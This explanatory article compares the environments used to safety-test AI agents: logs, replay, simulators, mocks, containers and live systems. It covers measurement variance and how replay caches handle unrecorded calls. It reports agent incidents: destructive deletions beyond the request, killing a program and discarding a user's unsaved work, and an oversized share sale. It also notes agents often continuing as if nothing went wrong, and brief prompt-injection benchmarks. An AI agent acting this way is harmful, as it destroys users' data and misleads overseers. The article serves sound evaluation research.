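# Recorded, simulated and live environments in testing the safety of AI agents

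## What an agent acts on during a safety test

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions as well as writing text. A program called a harness carries out those actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle for agents that work on a user's own machine. The harness sends the model the user's instruction and a description of the available tools. The model issues a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, read a file or query a service. The harness executes the call, sometimes after asking the user for approval, and returns the result to the model, which then issues another call or stops. A session can include hundreds of these rounds.

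Suppose an agent is told to free disk space on a shared server. It lists the largest folders, finds 200 gigabytes of old-looking files under a colleague's name, and must delete them, ask someone or look elsewhere. The environment is everything that responds to the agent's actions, which here means the file system, the server's other software and the colleagues. The state is the environment's current condition, which changes when the agent deletes a file. The trajectory is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and responses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state. An agent that books travel may say in its last message that it has made a booking, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

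### Why an agent needs an environment

A safety test of a chatbot can consist of a prompt, a reply and a rule for grading the reply. A test of an agent must also respond to the agent's actions, because each step depends on what the previous one returned. Those responses affect the rest of the run. For example, if the agent requests a list of folders on a shared drive and the list omits a colleague's folder, the tester never learns whether the agent would have deleted it.

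Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) note in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that a filter can catch a harmful sentence, but it is too late to filter a deletion once an agent has made it. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, of which 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Of those 207, 39% involved deletions and 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Where a report showed the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, so an agent's own account is a poor guide to the damage. Where a report allowed a judgment about recovery, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

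These reports cover only cases that someone noticed and posted, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of harm per session. But they make the disk-space task plausible. In one report, a user asked an agent to delete only the files the agent had created, and it deleted all the project's code.

Testers often grade the state in which the agent leaves the environment. In one task from *OSGuard* (2026), a set of desktop tasks with planted hazards, the agent is asked to copy a code repository into an existing folder that contains a file named KEEP.txt. The hazard is that the agent could overwrite or delete the files already there. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistant agents, unsafe side effects lower the score even when the agent finishes the main task, so an agent that freed disk space by destroying a colleague's work would lose points.

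### Kinds of environment

The simplest test material is a static log, a finished record of an agent's actions that a model reads but cannot alter, so no agent acts during the test. R-Judge, one of the resources in the survey by Li and colleagues, holds 569 such records and tests whether a model recognises the risks in them.

In recorded replay, the agent makes its own calls in a new run, and the environment returns responses saved from an earlier run. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents use tools, does this with a network wrapper. In record mode, the wrapper first looks for a stored response. If it finds none, it fetches one from the network and stores it where the rules allow. In replay mode, it serves only stored responses, which it finds by a key that identifies the tool, the provider and the request. If the agent makes a call for which the recording holds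 no response (a cache miss), no key matches and the wrapper returns the code REPLAY_MISS. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, has a "forensic" mode that only displays the record and a "mocked" mode that runs the recorded command again and serves saved results to it.

In a language-model simulation, a second model reads the agent's tool call and writes a plausible response in place of the tool, so the agent is not acting on a real file system or mail server. ToolEmu, an early benchmark of this kind, used GPT-4 to simulate 311 tools.

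A sandbox with mock services replaces the second model with ordinary code. A sandbox is an isolated environment where actions cannot affect outside systems, and a mock service is a small program that imitates a larger one. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a mock office whose inbox, calendar and cloud drive are Python objects filled with invented data. The agent's tools read and change these objects, and a checking function inspects them after the run. Other mocks keep no state, such as the standalone functions without side effects in *AgentHarm* (2024), which tests whether agents comply with harmful requests.

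A more realistic option is a container, a sealed-off software environment that testers can start from a saved image and throw away afterwards. The shell and file system inside it are real, with all their rules and error messages. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) starts every assessment from a fresh snapshot of the system.

The remaining kind of environment is a live system, which other people use while the agent acts on it. *MCP-Universe* (2025) connects agents to 11 working servers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to tools and data. Its finance tasks query Yahoo Finance for current market data. Reading share prices doesn't affect other users, but an agent's mistakes would affect them if it had write access to a live system.

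### The same deletion in each environment

Suppose the agent on the shared server lists the folders, deletes the colleague's folder and lists the folders again. For the replay, suppose also that the agent in the recorded run asked its user about the folder and left it alone.

| Environment | First listing | Deletion | Second listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static log | The model reads the listing that an earlier agent received | The model can only judge what the earlier agent did | The model reads on in the same record |
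| Recorded replay | The saved listing, exactly as the server once gave it | A cache miss | The saved listing again, with the folder still in it |
| Language-model simulation | A listing that the simulator invents | An invented confirmation or error | A new invention, without the folder if the simulator keeps track |
| Mock service with state | A listing of objects that the tester created | A confirmation, and the code removes the object | A listing without the folder |
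| Mock service without state | A prepared listing | A prepared confirmation | The prepared listing, with the folder still in it |
| Container with real software | The real command's output, on files that the tester planted | Real removal, or a refusal if permissions forbid it | The actual contents of the disk |
| Live system | The colleague's actual folder | Real removal or a real refusal | The actual contents, including any changes colleagues have made meanwhile |

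The replay returns the old listing because the two requests are identical and the key doesn't include what happened between them. An agent that still sees the folder after a confirmed deletion, as it would with the stateless mock, may well retry with a more forceful command. The test then measures how the agent handles a contradiction that the real server would never have produced.

Whether a simulated environment needs to keep track of an agent's actions depends on the purpose of the test. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a study of harmful tasks that one agent hands to another, uses a simulated tool layer that returns a well-formed response as if each call had succeeded. Its stated aim is to test the agent's willingness to act, so if the task is to delete data, the first deletion call is enough evidence. A tester who wants to know whether the agent notices its mistake, reports it or looks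 for a backup needs an environment where the results of later calls reflect the deletion.

Real software also produces responses that no tester thought to script. On a Linux server, deleting a file that a running program still has open does not free the space. The agent could delete the colleague's folder, find the disk as full as before and look for more to delete. A mock would behave this way only if its programmer had foreseen it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which gives agents long tasks in desktop programs, documents a related failure. An agent running on GPT-5.5 had to place an animated logo in a LibreOffice presentation. It killed LibreOffice with a command broad enough to close any of the user's open documents. When the program restarted, its built-in protection against data loss offered to recover the unsaved work and asked for confirmation before discarding it. The agent confirmed that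 the work should be discarded and still earned a partial score of 0.75 on the visible task.

### What existing benchmarks use

Li and colleagues sort benchmarks by what they call environment fidelity into five categories: static or offline, emulated by a language model, sandboxed-interactive, containerized, and live. Of the 40 benchmarks of agent behaviour they classify, which appeared between April 2023 and March 2026, 34 are sandboxed, 4 are containerized, 1 is live and 1, ToolEmu, is emulated. The count excludes static logs. Li and colleagues list R-Judge separately, among five adjacent resources, because it tests recognition of risk rather than behaviour. They also claim that fidelity biases the safety figures benchmarks report, but this needs separate evidence.

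This axis has no category for recorded replay. The static category covers logs with no live interaction, but under replay the agent does interact, and it can make a call that the recording does not cover. Replay also has no obvious position on the axis, because a saved response from a real server is more authentic than anything a mock returns, but the state behind it is fixed. Fidelity has several components, and *LiveClawBench* lists interfaces, files, commands and persistent state among those that jointly determine how an agent performs. Replay can reproduce the wording of a response perfectly without having any persistent state.

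The survey's category labels also do not always match the definitions above. The one benchmark labelled "live", *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), tests web agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. The paper describes it as running on isolated clones of GitLab and Reddit that do not affect real users or the live web, so it belongs with the containers. *AgentDojo* is labelled containerized, but its services are Python objects, so it belongs with the mock services. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is labelled sandboxed, but it is built on real servers and takes its tasks from *MCP-Universe*. It belongs with the live systems, at least where its tasks query services in current use. These three changes cancel out, so the totals stay at 34, 4 and 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some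 benchmarks sit near a boundary and publish each coding for others to check.

The broad picture still holds, but "sandboxed" covers a wide range of test setups. The 34 include the servers of *MCP-SafetyBench* as well as InjecAgent, which, according to Debenedetti and colleagues, gives the model a single prepared piece of data as a tool's output and never tests its planning.

### Repeatable, realistic and harmless

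An environment is repeatable if the same call in the same state always gets the same response. It is realistic if the response matches what the real system would have returned, and harmless if nothing the agent does affects people or systems outside the test. Testers often want all three properties and call the result a sandbox, as though isolating an environment also made it repeatable and realistic. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, treat containment, fidelity and transfer to the real world as separate assumptions that each need their own support. They imagine a robot controller that passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact on real hardware, because the simulator idealised the gripper and the timing. Such a suite could be harmless and repeatable without being realistic.

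Replaying a recorded session can change the live environment. *NovaFabric* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the recorder, from September 2026, had a replay mode that replaced the model's responses with saved ones but still called the tools. None of ten replayed scenarios called a live model, as guaranteed, but their tool calls went to the live environment, and only two scenarios ran to completion. If the recorded session had included deleting a colleague's folder, replaying it would have sent the deletion to the server again. The version that *NovaFabric* describes in October also returns saved results for tools that use the Model Context Protocol.

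Containers have limits in both isolation and realism. *FDE-Bench* (2026) lets agents run arbitrary shell commands while they configure software, inside containers whose outgoing traffic passes through a logged filter. Its documentation states that this isolation guards against accidental and opportunistic access, but not against a hostile model that attacks the operating system's kernel. It also warns that scores do not carry over to live clusters with many users, real traffic and real credentials. The disk-space server is a system of that type. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) rates realism and sandboxing separately. It credits VisualWebArena, the collection of cloned websites that *WASP* is built on, with realism because the clones are faithful, and with sandboxing because its containers reset to the same starting point.

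### Mixed environments

Many tests combine several kinds of environment. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for probing customised agents, has a language model design harmless stand-ins for real tools. For each tool, that model chooses either fixed code or a prompt to another model, and the agent sees the same name and description either way. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025), another of the 34 sandboxed benchmarks, has a code-running tool that always returns "Code passed all tests" and another tool that a language model emulates. Identifying whether a recording, a program or a model produced each response is more informative than giving the whole environment a single label.

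Some test environments combine recording and simulation. *Firefly* (2026), a system for training and testing agents on tool calls, stores outputs from real services. When an agent repeats a stored call exactly, the system returns the stored output. When a call differs only in a minor detail, such as the file format, a language model writes a new response based on the stored ones. The system rejects any other call with an error. In its evaluation, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real outputs.

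In other tests the source changes partway through the trajectory. A tester might keep the opening of a real session on the shared server, up to the listing that shows the colleague's folder, and have a simulator produce the responses after that. The listing is authentic, but if the recorded agent never opened the folder, the simulator has to make up its contents. One simulator may fill it with temporary files and another with the only copy of somebody's thesis data, so the same deletion would look prudent in one run and disastrous in the other. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which studies the diagnosis of agent failures, also restores a stored trajectory and has a model continue it, but its customers, orders and documents were synthetic from the start. It checks that the starting state is identical before scoring anything, so the stored and continued parts join exactly.

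The most common mixture is real software with invented contents. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes 200 ordinary file-system tasks, 31 of them about deletion and cleanup, in home folders for users such as "alice". In the 63 tasks it marks as sensitive, the agent must ask permission before acting. A container built this way can enforce file permissions exactly as a production server would, even though no real person uses the account. An agent that checked when the account's user last logged in, or whether any running job used the folder, might find no history. It could take that as a sign that the files are abandoned or that it is being tested.

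## What makes a test repeatable

An agent that deletes the colleague's folder on Monday may leave it alone on Tuesday. The model draws each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. The colleague may also have changed some files on the server overnight. A tester who sees only the two results can't tell whether the model's sampling or a change on the server caused the difference.

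### Two sources of variation

Let S be the score of a test, such as the share of tasks in which the agent does something unsafe, and let E be the environment in which the test takes place. The law of total variance splits the variation in S into two parts:

Var(S) = 𝔼[Var(S | E)] + Var(𝔼[S | E])

Here 𝔼 means an average. The first term is the variation between runs in the same environment, averaged over the environments the tester might have met. It comes from the model's sampling. The second term measures how much the average score varies between environments. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the same law to separate variation in a model's answers to a given question from variation due to the choice of questions.

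Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the agent has a 20% chance of acting unsafely in each. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A tester measures model A in March and model B in April. Between the two tests, a website redesign makes any agent certain to act unsafely in five of the tasks. The expected unsafe rate rises from 20% to 24%, so B will tend to look 4 points worse even if the two models behave identically.

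The standard error of the difference between two separate measurements is √2 times as large, about 5.7 points, so a careful tester would conclude nothing from one run of each model. With 25 runs per task, it falls to about 1.1 points. But the extra runs shrink only the first term, so the 4 points from the redesign remain and now look like a clear difference between the models.

### How large each source is

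Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two harnesses and at two temperature settings, ten times each, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, producing 60,000 trajectories. The success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. Results still varied at zero, because rounding and the way servers batch requests can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally likely. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and each then continued from different text.

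An agent's average score can stay stable across runs while its results on individual scenarios vary. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, reports that over five runs of one configuration, the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. Individual runs matter in a safety test because a single deletion can do harm. An agent that deletes a folder in 20% of runs has a 67% chance of doing so at least once in five runs. Small differences between agents also take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on their 500 tasks takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36.

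A tester can measure how much changes in the environment affect scores by grading the same agent outputs at different times. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip. Its grader checks an agent's claims against the current versions of the webpages that the agent cites. The mean score for one set of outputs was 68.98% at first, 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days. Because the outputs stayed the same, the drop of 7.6 points came from changes on the web, apart from any inconsistency in the grading model.

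Live tasks can also stop working. *Fara-7B* (2025), the report on a model that operates a web browser, describes removing about 48 impossible tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark and updating the dates in another 50. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of sampled tasks from Mind2Web, another web benchmark, expired within a year. Websites' defences against bots can block an agent one day and let it through another. *TimeWarp* (2026) lists these defences among the obstacles to testing on the live web.

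Two laboratories could both run a test in containers sealed off from the internet and still give the agent different tests, because the containers' computing resources can differ. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model attempted the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, under six settings for resources such as memory. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one, partly because fewer containers crashed. Above about three times the recommended resources, success rose faster than crashes fell, because the agent could also install large packages and run programs that need a lot of memory.

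### Giving two models the same environment

When two models face the same tasks in the same environment, the variance of the difference between their scores is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two scores tend to rise and fall together. If both models are tested on the redesigned website, the five broken tasks lower both scores and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. Wang compares this to exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's paper and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's paper may simply have been easier.

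Testing models on the same problems can make much smaller differences detectable when testers also average over repeated runs. Wang gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two models that each solve about half of them. If the models received different problems, the gap between their scores would have to reach 11 points to pass the usual test of significance. It would have to reach 8 points if they received the same problems, and only 2 to 4 if testers also averaged over many answers. These figures come from tests of correctness, and Wang leaves open whether other kinds of evaluation follow the same pattern.

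Testing two models in the same environment cancels out only the effects that are the same for both. One Terminal-Bench task, for example, involves fitting a statistical model. Anthropic found that some models begin by installing the standard Python data packages, which under tight limits uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and can succeed. Testing both kinds of model under the same tight limit gives a precise comparison, but the difference it measures applies to that limit and might shrink or reverse under another.

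### Recording and looking up responses

A live service can change between one model's test and the next, so testers record its responses. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use ten tools, for things like maps, train times and weather, to plan trips for groups of simulated travellers. The tools draw on a cache of 253,533 stored responses.

Suppose the agent asks for trains from Beijing to Xi'an on 1 October. The recording system intercepts the request before it reaches the real service. It then rewrites the arguments in a standard form, so that a request with the date first can match one with the cities first. The system uses these standardised arguments as the key for storing the service's response, in a separate file for each tool. Cheng and colleagues build the cache in "online mode", which contacts the real service only when it finds no stored response,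 as the record mode of *Beyond Task Success* does.

Scoring normally runs in isolated mode, where the system never contacts the service. It normalises each new call in the same way and looks up the key. If it finds an exact match, it returns the stored response. Otherwise, a language model writes a response based on the eight most similar stored calls, and the system logs the request so that researchers can fetch a real answer later.

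The normalisation can be too weak or too strong. Cheng and colleagues report misses caused by a different search radius or slightly different coordinates. A rule that ignored the date would return October's trains for a journey in January. *Firefly* leaves some of these decisions to a language model, which returns a stored output unchanged if, for instance, two calls differ only in the plural form of a search term. No normalisation rule would remove the deleted folder from the replayed listing. *TVCACHE* (2026) describes the same problem with files that an agent edits and reads again.

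In *GroupTravelBench*, the share of calls that the cache could answer ranged from 38% for GPT-5.1 to 67% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so much more of GPT-5.1's environment was simulated. The simulated responses may not repeat exactly either. Cheng and colleagues run the simulating model at temperature zero and treat its responses as deterministic, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that temperature zero did not make their agents deterministic. Simulated responses also never enter the main cache, so the same unmatched request can receive a different response next time.

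Cheng and colleagues compared isolated and online mode for four models. The scores differed by at most 0.07 on their measure of how well a plan suits the group, and by at most 0.55 points on the average of their other measures. They describe these differences as well within the variation between trials. For GPT-5.1, however, both differences, though small, are larger than the standard deviations over three trials, which were 0.02 and 0.21. A bigger limitation is that online mode also checks the cache first, and its hit rates were almost the same as in isolated mode. The comparison therefore shows that simulated responses did about as well as live ones when the cache had no stored response, but not whether the stored responses were still up to date.

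### Recording a browser session

A website is harder to record than a travel tool, because loading one page can trigger dozens of requests. *TRACE* is a set of programs for recording browsing sessions. A person completes a task once in a specially equipped browser, which saves the clicks and keystrokes, the structure of each page, screenshots, cookies and all the browser's web traffic. Other programs then extract the login details so that testers can replace them with dummy ones. They also list the advertising and tracking addresses that the replay can ignore.

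During a replay the browser stays offline by default. For each request, *TRACE* first looks for a stored request with the same method (such as fetching a page or submitting a form) and the same address. Many addresses contain a timestamp or tracking code that changes on every visit, so the system next looks for a stored address with similar characters. If several candidates remain, a language model can choose between them. The system reuses that choice in later runs, so the replay is repeatable even if the choice was wrong. For example, if the addresses of two product pages differ by a single digit, an agent that requests one page could receive the other every time.

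The first release of *TRACE* contains six tasks, including following a user on GitHub and buying an item on Amazon. Recording them took less than 40 minutes, whereas building TheAgentCompany, an imitation workplace for testing agents, took about 3,000 hours of work. But *TRACE* captures only the pages that one person visited on the way to one goal, while a rebuilt site also has pages that person didn't visit.

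### Replaying part of a run

Recordings can include the model's outputs as well as the tools' responses. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every point at which an agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides which step comes next. The paper calls these points boundaries because a second run could diverge at any of them. At each boundary, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model version in an unchangeable record called an envelope.

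Chronicle finds an envelope by the boundary's name and the number of times the run has crossed it. On the shared server, the two folder listings would be list[1] and list[2]. If the agent deleted the folder between the two listings, a replay would show the folder only in the first, whereas a cache keyed on arguments would return the same listing twice. This works only while the new run follows the recorded pattern. A third listing would have no envelope, so Chronicle would stop with an error. It would not detect calls to two different tools being made in reversed order, because it counts the calls under each name separately.

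In full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output, so only the ordinary code between the boundaries runs. In cut-point replay, the developer chooses which boundaries run live with new code, and the rest return their recorded outputs. In one of Chawla and Koul's examples, an agent was asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares and instead sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer adds a cap to the trading tool, then runs the new tool on the model's recorded order. The test passes if the cap blocks the sale.

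Chawla and Koul tried this on six incidents, including the deletion of a production file. Twenty full replays of the set did not diverge. In all six cases, the original code failed the cut-point tests, while the repaired code and a harmless edit passed. All three versions failed a comparison test that returned recorded outputs at every boundary, because the repaired tool never ran.

They also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, such as changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". The cut-point tests detected 51 of them, and the comparison test detected none. Of the 141 undetected alterations, 110 made no difference on the recorded input and 31 changed only details that the tests ignore, such as a status label. None of the 141 let the unsafe action through.

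All six agents used fixed stand-ins for the model, so the twenty identical replays confirm that the lookup works but do not test it with a model whose output varies. A live step can still behave differently if its tool reads a clock or database internally. Chawla and Koul also advise pointing a live step at a sandbox if its tool can destroy something. For a safety tester, the main limitation is that a passing test shows only that the cap stopped this particular order. Estimating how often a model would place such an order requires running the model again.

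### How much agents vary when the tools do not

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, used ten simulated tools, for things like email, calendars and contacts, that always returned the same output for the same input, so that differences between runs would come from the models. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1.0, a common default, giving 1,140 trajectories.

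Yagubyan compared the runs of each task in pairs. Tool-sequence similarity is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one run's list of tool names into the other's, and n is the length of the longer list. If one run lists, searches and deletes, and another only lists and deletes, the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Argument consistency is the share of argument values that two runs have in common at the same step. Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87. Argument consistency averaged 0.69, but fell to 0.52 on vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?" Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched word for word.

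Agents with more consistent tool sequences also completed more tasks correctly, at 90% against 61% for the less consistent half. Argument consistency had no significant relation to correctness, and Yagubyan calls variation in arguments benign. That conclusion doesn't hold for safety. Searching for "Alice" or "alice" makes no difference, but two runs with identical tool sequences can call a deletion tool on different files, with one removing temporary files and the other a thesis.

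When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests that checking those steps would catch most of the variation. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so the first two steps were most of a typical run. A session with hundreds of calls has many more places to diverge. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind current ones, which may be more consistent. The figures do show that an agent's behavior can vary a good deal even when its tools are perfectly repeatable.

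### Transcripts, environments and findings

Chronicle's full replay repeats a transcript with every message and response unchanged, which helps a developer study an accident. Running the replay a thousand times provides no more evidence about the model than the original run did.

To estimate how often an agent acts unsafely, a tester has to run it repeatedly in the same environment and leave the model free to act differently each time. Yagubyan's tools allow this, as does a server that testers can reset to a saved state. The transcripts will differ, and that variation is part of the result.

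Reproducing a finding means reaching the same conclusion in a new test, possibly with other tasks and another environment, so it doesn't require a repeatable environment. Huang and colleagues ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and graded each batch promptly. The web had changed, but the new scores showed no systematic decline, and the differences between agents were large compared with the changes from run to run. Conversely, an agent might delete the colleague's folder in every run on one saved server because the folder happens to be called "old_backup". Another laboratory could repeat that result exactly from the same saved server but fail to find it on any other.

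### Repeatable and wrong

Freezing the environment stops its effect from varying but does not remove the effect. Let θ be the rate of unsafe actions in real use, and let e be the one environment that the tester has frozen. The expected squared error of the test is:

Var(S | e) + (𝔼[S | e] − θ)²

More runs reduce the first term but not the second, which is the squared bias. If the agent acts unsafely in 5% of runs on the frozen server and 20% in real use, 10,000 independent runs on the frozen server will give an estimate close to 5%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. On a live server the results would have varied more, and the tester might have noticed that the environment mattered.

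Faults of this kind have persisted in widely used benchmarks. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks for its version 2.1, including some that no agent had solved. The largest gains came on tasks where outdated components, unsuitable resource limits or faulty instructions had caused the failures. After the changes, no task remained unsolved. Because the earlier failures were perfectly consistent, a tester could easily have mistaken them for a limit on what agents can do.

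SWE-bench Verified, on which Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run variation, has problems that more runs can't fix. OpenAI found that it no longer gave a meaningful signal about software skills, because its design was flawed and models had seen test material during training (contamination). OpenAI also warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

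The same thing can happen with the shared server. If it was recorded in a week when the colleague's folder was elsewhere, no agent can delete the folder, and the measured rate will be zero every time. Testing on copies recorded on several dates would reveal some of this error, because the differences between their results give an estimate of Var(𝔼[S | E]). It would not reveal a fault that all the copies share, such as a recording account without permission to see colleagues' folders.

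## What a recording cannot answer

A recording contains responses only to the actions the recorded agent took. On the shared server, that agent listed the folders, asked its user about the colleague's files and left them alone. The recording contains the listing and the user's reply, but not what would have happened after a deletion. Recording on more dates or from a better account would not help, because nobody ran the delete command. This is a problem for safety testing, where the usual question is whether a new agent will do something the old one did not.

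### How soon a run leaves the recording

Suppose that at each step the new agent has probability q of making the same call as the recorded agent. If the steps are independent, the probability that a run of T steps never diverges is:

P(no divergence) = q^T

With q = 0.95 and T = 20, 36% of runs stay on the recording to the end. An agent that matches 99% of the time stays on it in 37% of 100-step runs and 5% of 300-step runs. For 90% of 100-step runs to stay on the recording, q would have to be about 0.999.

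Real steps are not independent, so the exact probability that a run stays on the recording for T steps is the product q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T, where each factor is the chance of matching at that step given that the run has matched so far. Match rates also differ between tasks. If an agent always matches on half the tasks and matches 90% of the time on the rest, its average q is still 0.95, but 56% of its 20-step runs stay on the recording.

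In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured divergence by swapping one model for another partway through a task. Two Qwen models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters, tried to fix software bugs from SWE-bench Verified by issuing shell commands. At points 30% and 70% of the way through each finished run, Gonuguntla rebuilt the container by rerunning the earlier commands, then let either the other model or the same model continue. Only one of 11,702 commands gave a mismatched return code during rebuilding. The same-model continuations served as controls, because a model's output can vary even at temperature zero.

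After a swap at the 30% point, 74% to 77% of continuations diverged at their first command, compared with 35% and 6% in the two sets of controls. On average, 3% to 8% of the old run's remaining commands came before the first difference, compared with 34% to 39% after a swap at the 70% point. A constant q describes these runs badly, because q was very low just after an early swap and higher late in the task, when the new model took over work that was mostly done.

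Gonuguntla counted any difference in the text of a command as divergence, so two ways of listing the same folder would count. A looser rule would count fewer runs as diverging from the recording. But the swaps also changed some results. Gonuguntla tried to predict whether each swap would succeed from the new model's own logged run on the same bug. These predictions missed all three swaps that succeeded and included two successes that did not occur. Five cases are very few, and both models were weak, solving at most 3% of the bugs in their unswapped runs. Still, a rule that always predicted failure would have got two of the five right.

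Under exact matching, a new agent that never diverges from the recording makes the same calls as the recorded agent, so the tester already knows what those calls did. Any new behavior appears at or after the point of divergence, where the recording can no longer supply responses.

### What the agent receives after a cache miss

When the agent makes a call that the recording does not contain, the environment has to return something. Testers have four main options, and each distorts a safety score differently.

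| Response to a cache miss | When the agent tries to delete the colleague's folder | Effect on the safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Return an error | The command fails for no real reason | Hides later harm, blocks careful checks and may provoke a more forceful command |
| Serve the nearest recorded response | The agent receives a confirmation saved from a different deletion | Can lead the agent to act on facts about the wrong folder |
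| Have a model write a response | The agent receives an invented confirmation or error | Makes the outcome depend on what the model invents |
| Run the call for real | The folder disappears, or the server refuses | Gives an authentic response, but may do real damage or contradict the recording |

Returning an error for any unrecorded call is the easiest option to reproduce. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) records an agent's successful run on live servers, works out which effects any solution must produce, and then tests other agents under replay. An agent that finds a new route fails the task because its unrecorded calls return errors. Human reviewers checked all 750 results for one model and agreed with about 95% of the passes but only 74% of the grader's verdicts overall, so most of the disputes concerned failures. The replay rule may explain some of these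 disputes, but the grader can also fail to recognise a valid substitute for a tool.

Kamiński and colleagues therefore describe their scores as lower bounds on what agents can do. A lower bound is a cautious estimate in a test of ability, but it understates the risk in a test of how much damage an agent can do, because an agent that would have found a destructive route looks harmless.

Errors can also count against a careful agent. Before deleting anything, it might check when the colleague last opened the folder or whether a backup exists. If the recorded agent made neither check, either call returns an error, and the new agent has to decide with less information than it would have on the real server.

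Tests of agents that operate phones and desktops show a similar bias. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) notes that tests comparing an agent's steps with recorded ones count any exploratory step outside the data as a failure, and that human checkers often give higher scores. *UItron* (2025), which describes one such agent, reports that the same model did better online than on recorded steps, and attributes this to being able to explore and recover from mistakes.

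More recordings can reduce the problem. For *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents for older adults, annotators completed each task in several ways on physical phones. The researchers then merged equivalent screens into a graph, so an agent can begin on one person's route and finish on another's. But the graph contains only valid routes, so safety testers cannot use it to follow an agent that does something harmful, such as wiping the phone.

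Returning the closest recorded response avoids the error but may give the agent information about something else. If the agent asks who owns the colleague's folder and receives the answer for its own temporary folder, deleting the colleague's folder will look permissible. *TRAP* (2026) treats such mix-ups as an attack, saving a real tool result from one run and delivering it to another without telling the agent to do anything wrong. A separate checker then reloads the stored state to see whether the misplaced result caused an error. A lookup that matches requests too loosely causes the same mix-up by accident, and the tester may blame the agent.

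When a language model writes a response that the recording lacks, the run can continue, but part of the score then depends on that model. The simulator built by Cheng and colleagues is guided by eight similar calls, which would help little with a deletion if none of them had deleted anything.

Sending a call to the live server gets a real response, but one that reflects any changes since the recording. Kamiński and colleagues ran 246 of their recorded trajectories again on the live servers. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% reproduced their recorded effects identically. Almost all the others still worked but returned something different. The share of identical results was 90% for developer tools and 19% to 25% for searches of scholarly and government sources. An agent could therefore see a folder in a recorded listing, try to delete it on the live server and find that it is no longer there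 because a colleague has since moved it.

### Firefly's two-stage lookup

*Firefly* combines several of these options. It was built mainly to train agents, and its store holds the outputs of 993 real tools. A simple program first answers calls identical to stored ones and rejects calls that resemble nothing in the store. A language model then decides whether each remaining call gets a stored output, a newly written one or an error.

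*Firefly* reports how often each outcome occurred over 124,765 calls in 16 evaluations:

| Outcome | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| Identical call, stored output | 33.1% |
| Equivalent call, stored output | 18.4% |
| Output written by the model | 13.8% |
| Error from the model | 34.7% |

The earlier figure of 78.9% real outputs excludes calls that received an error. Of all calls, 51.5% received a real output and more than a third received an error.

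*Firefly* also ranks the stored calls from a task's own reference run ahead of all others. Some of its tools, such as weather services, return different results each time, and the correct answer to a task depends on the response that the reference run received.

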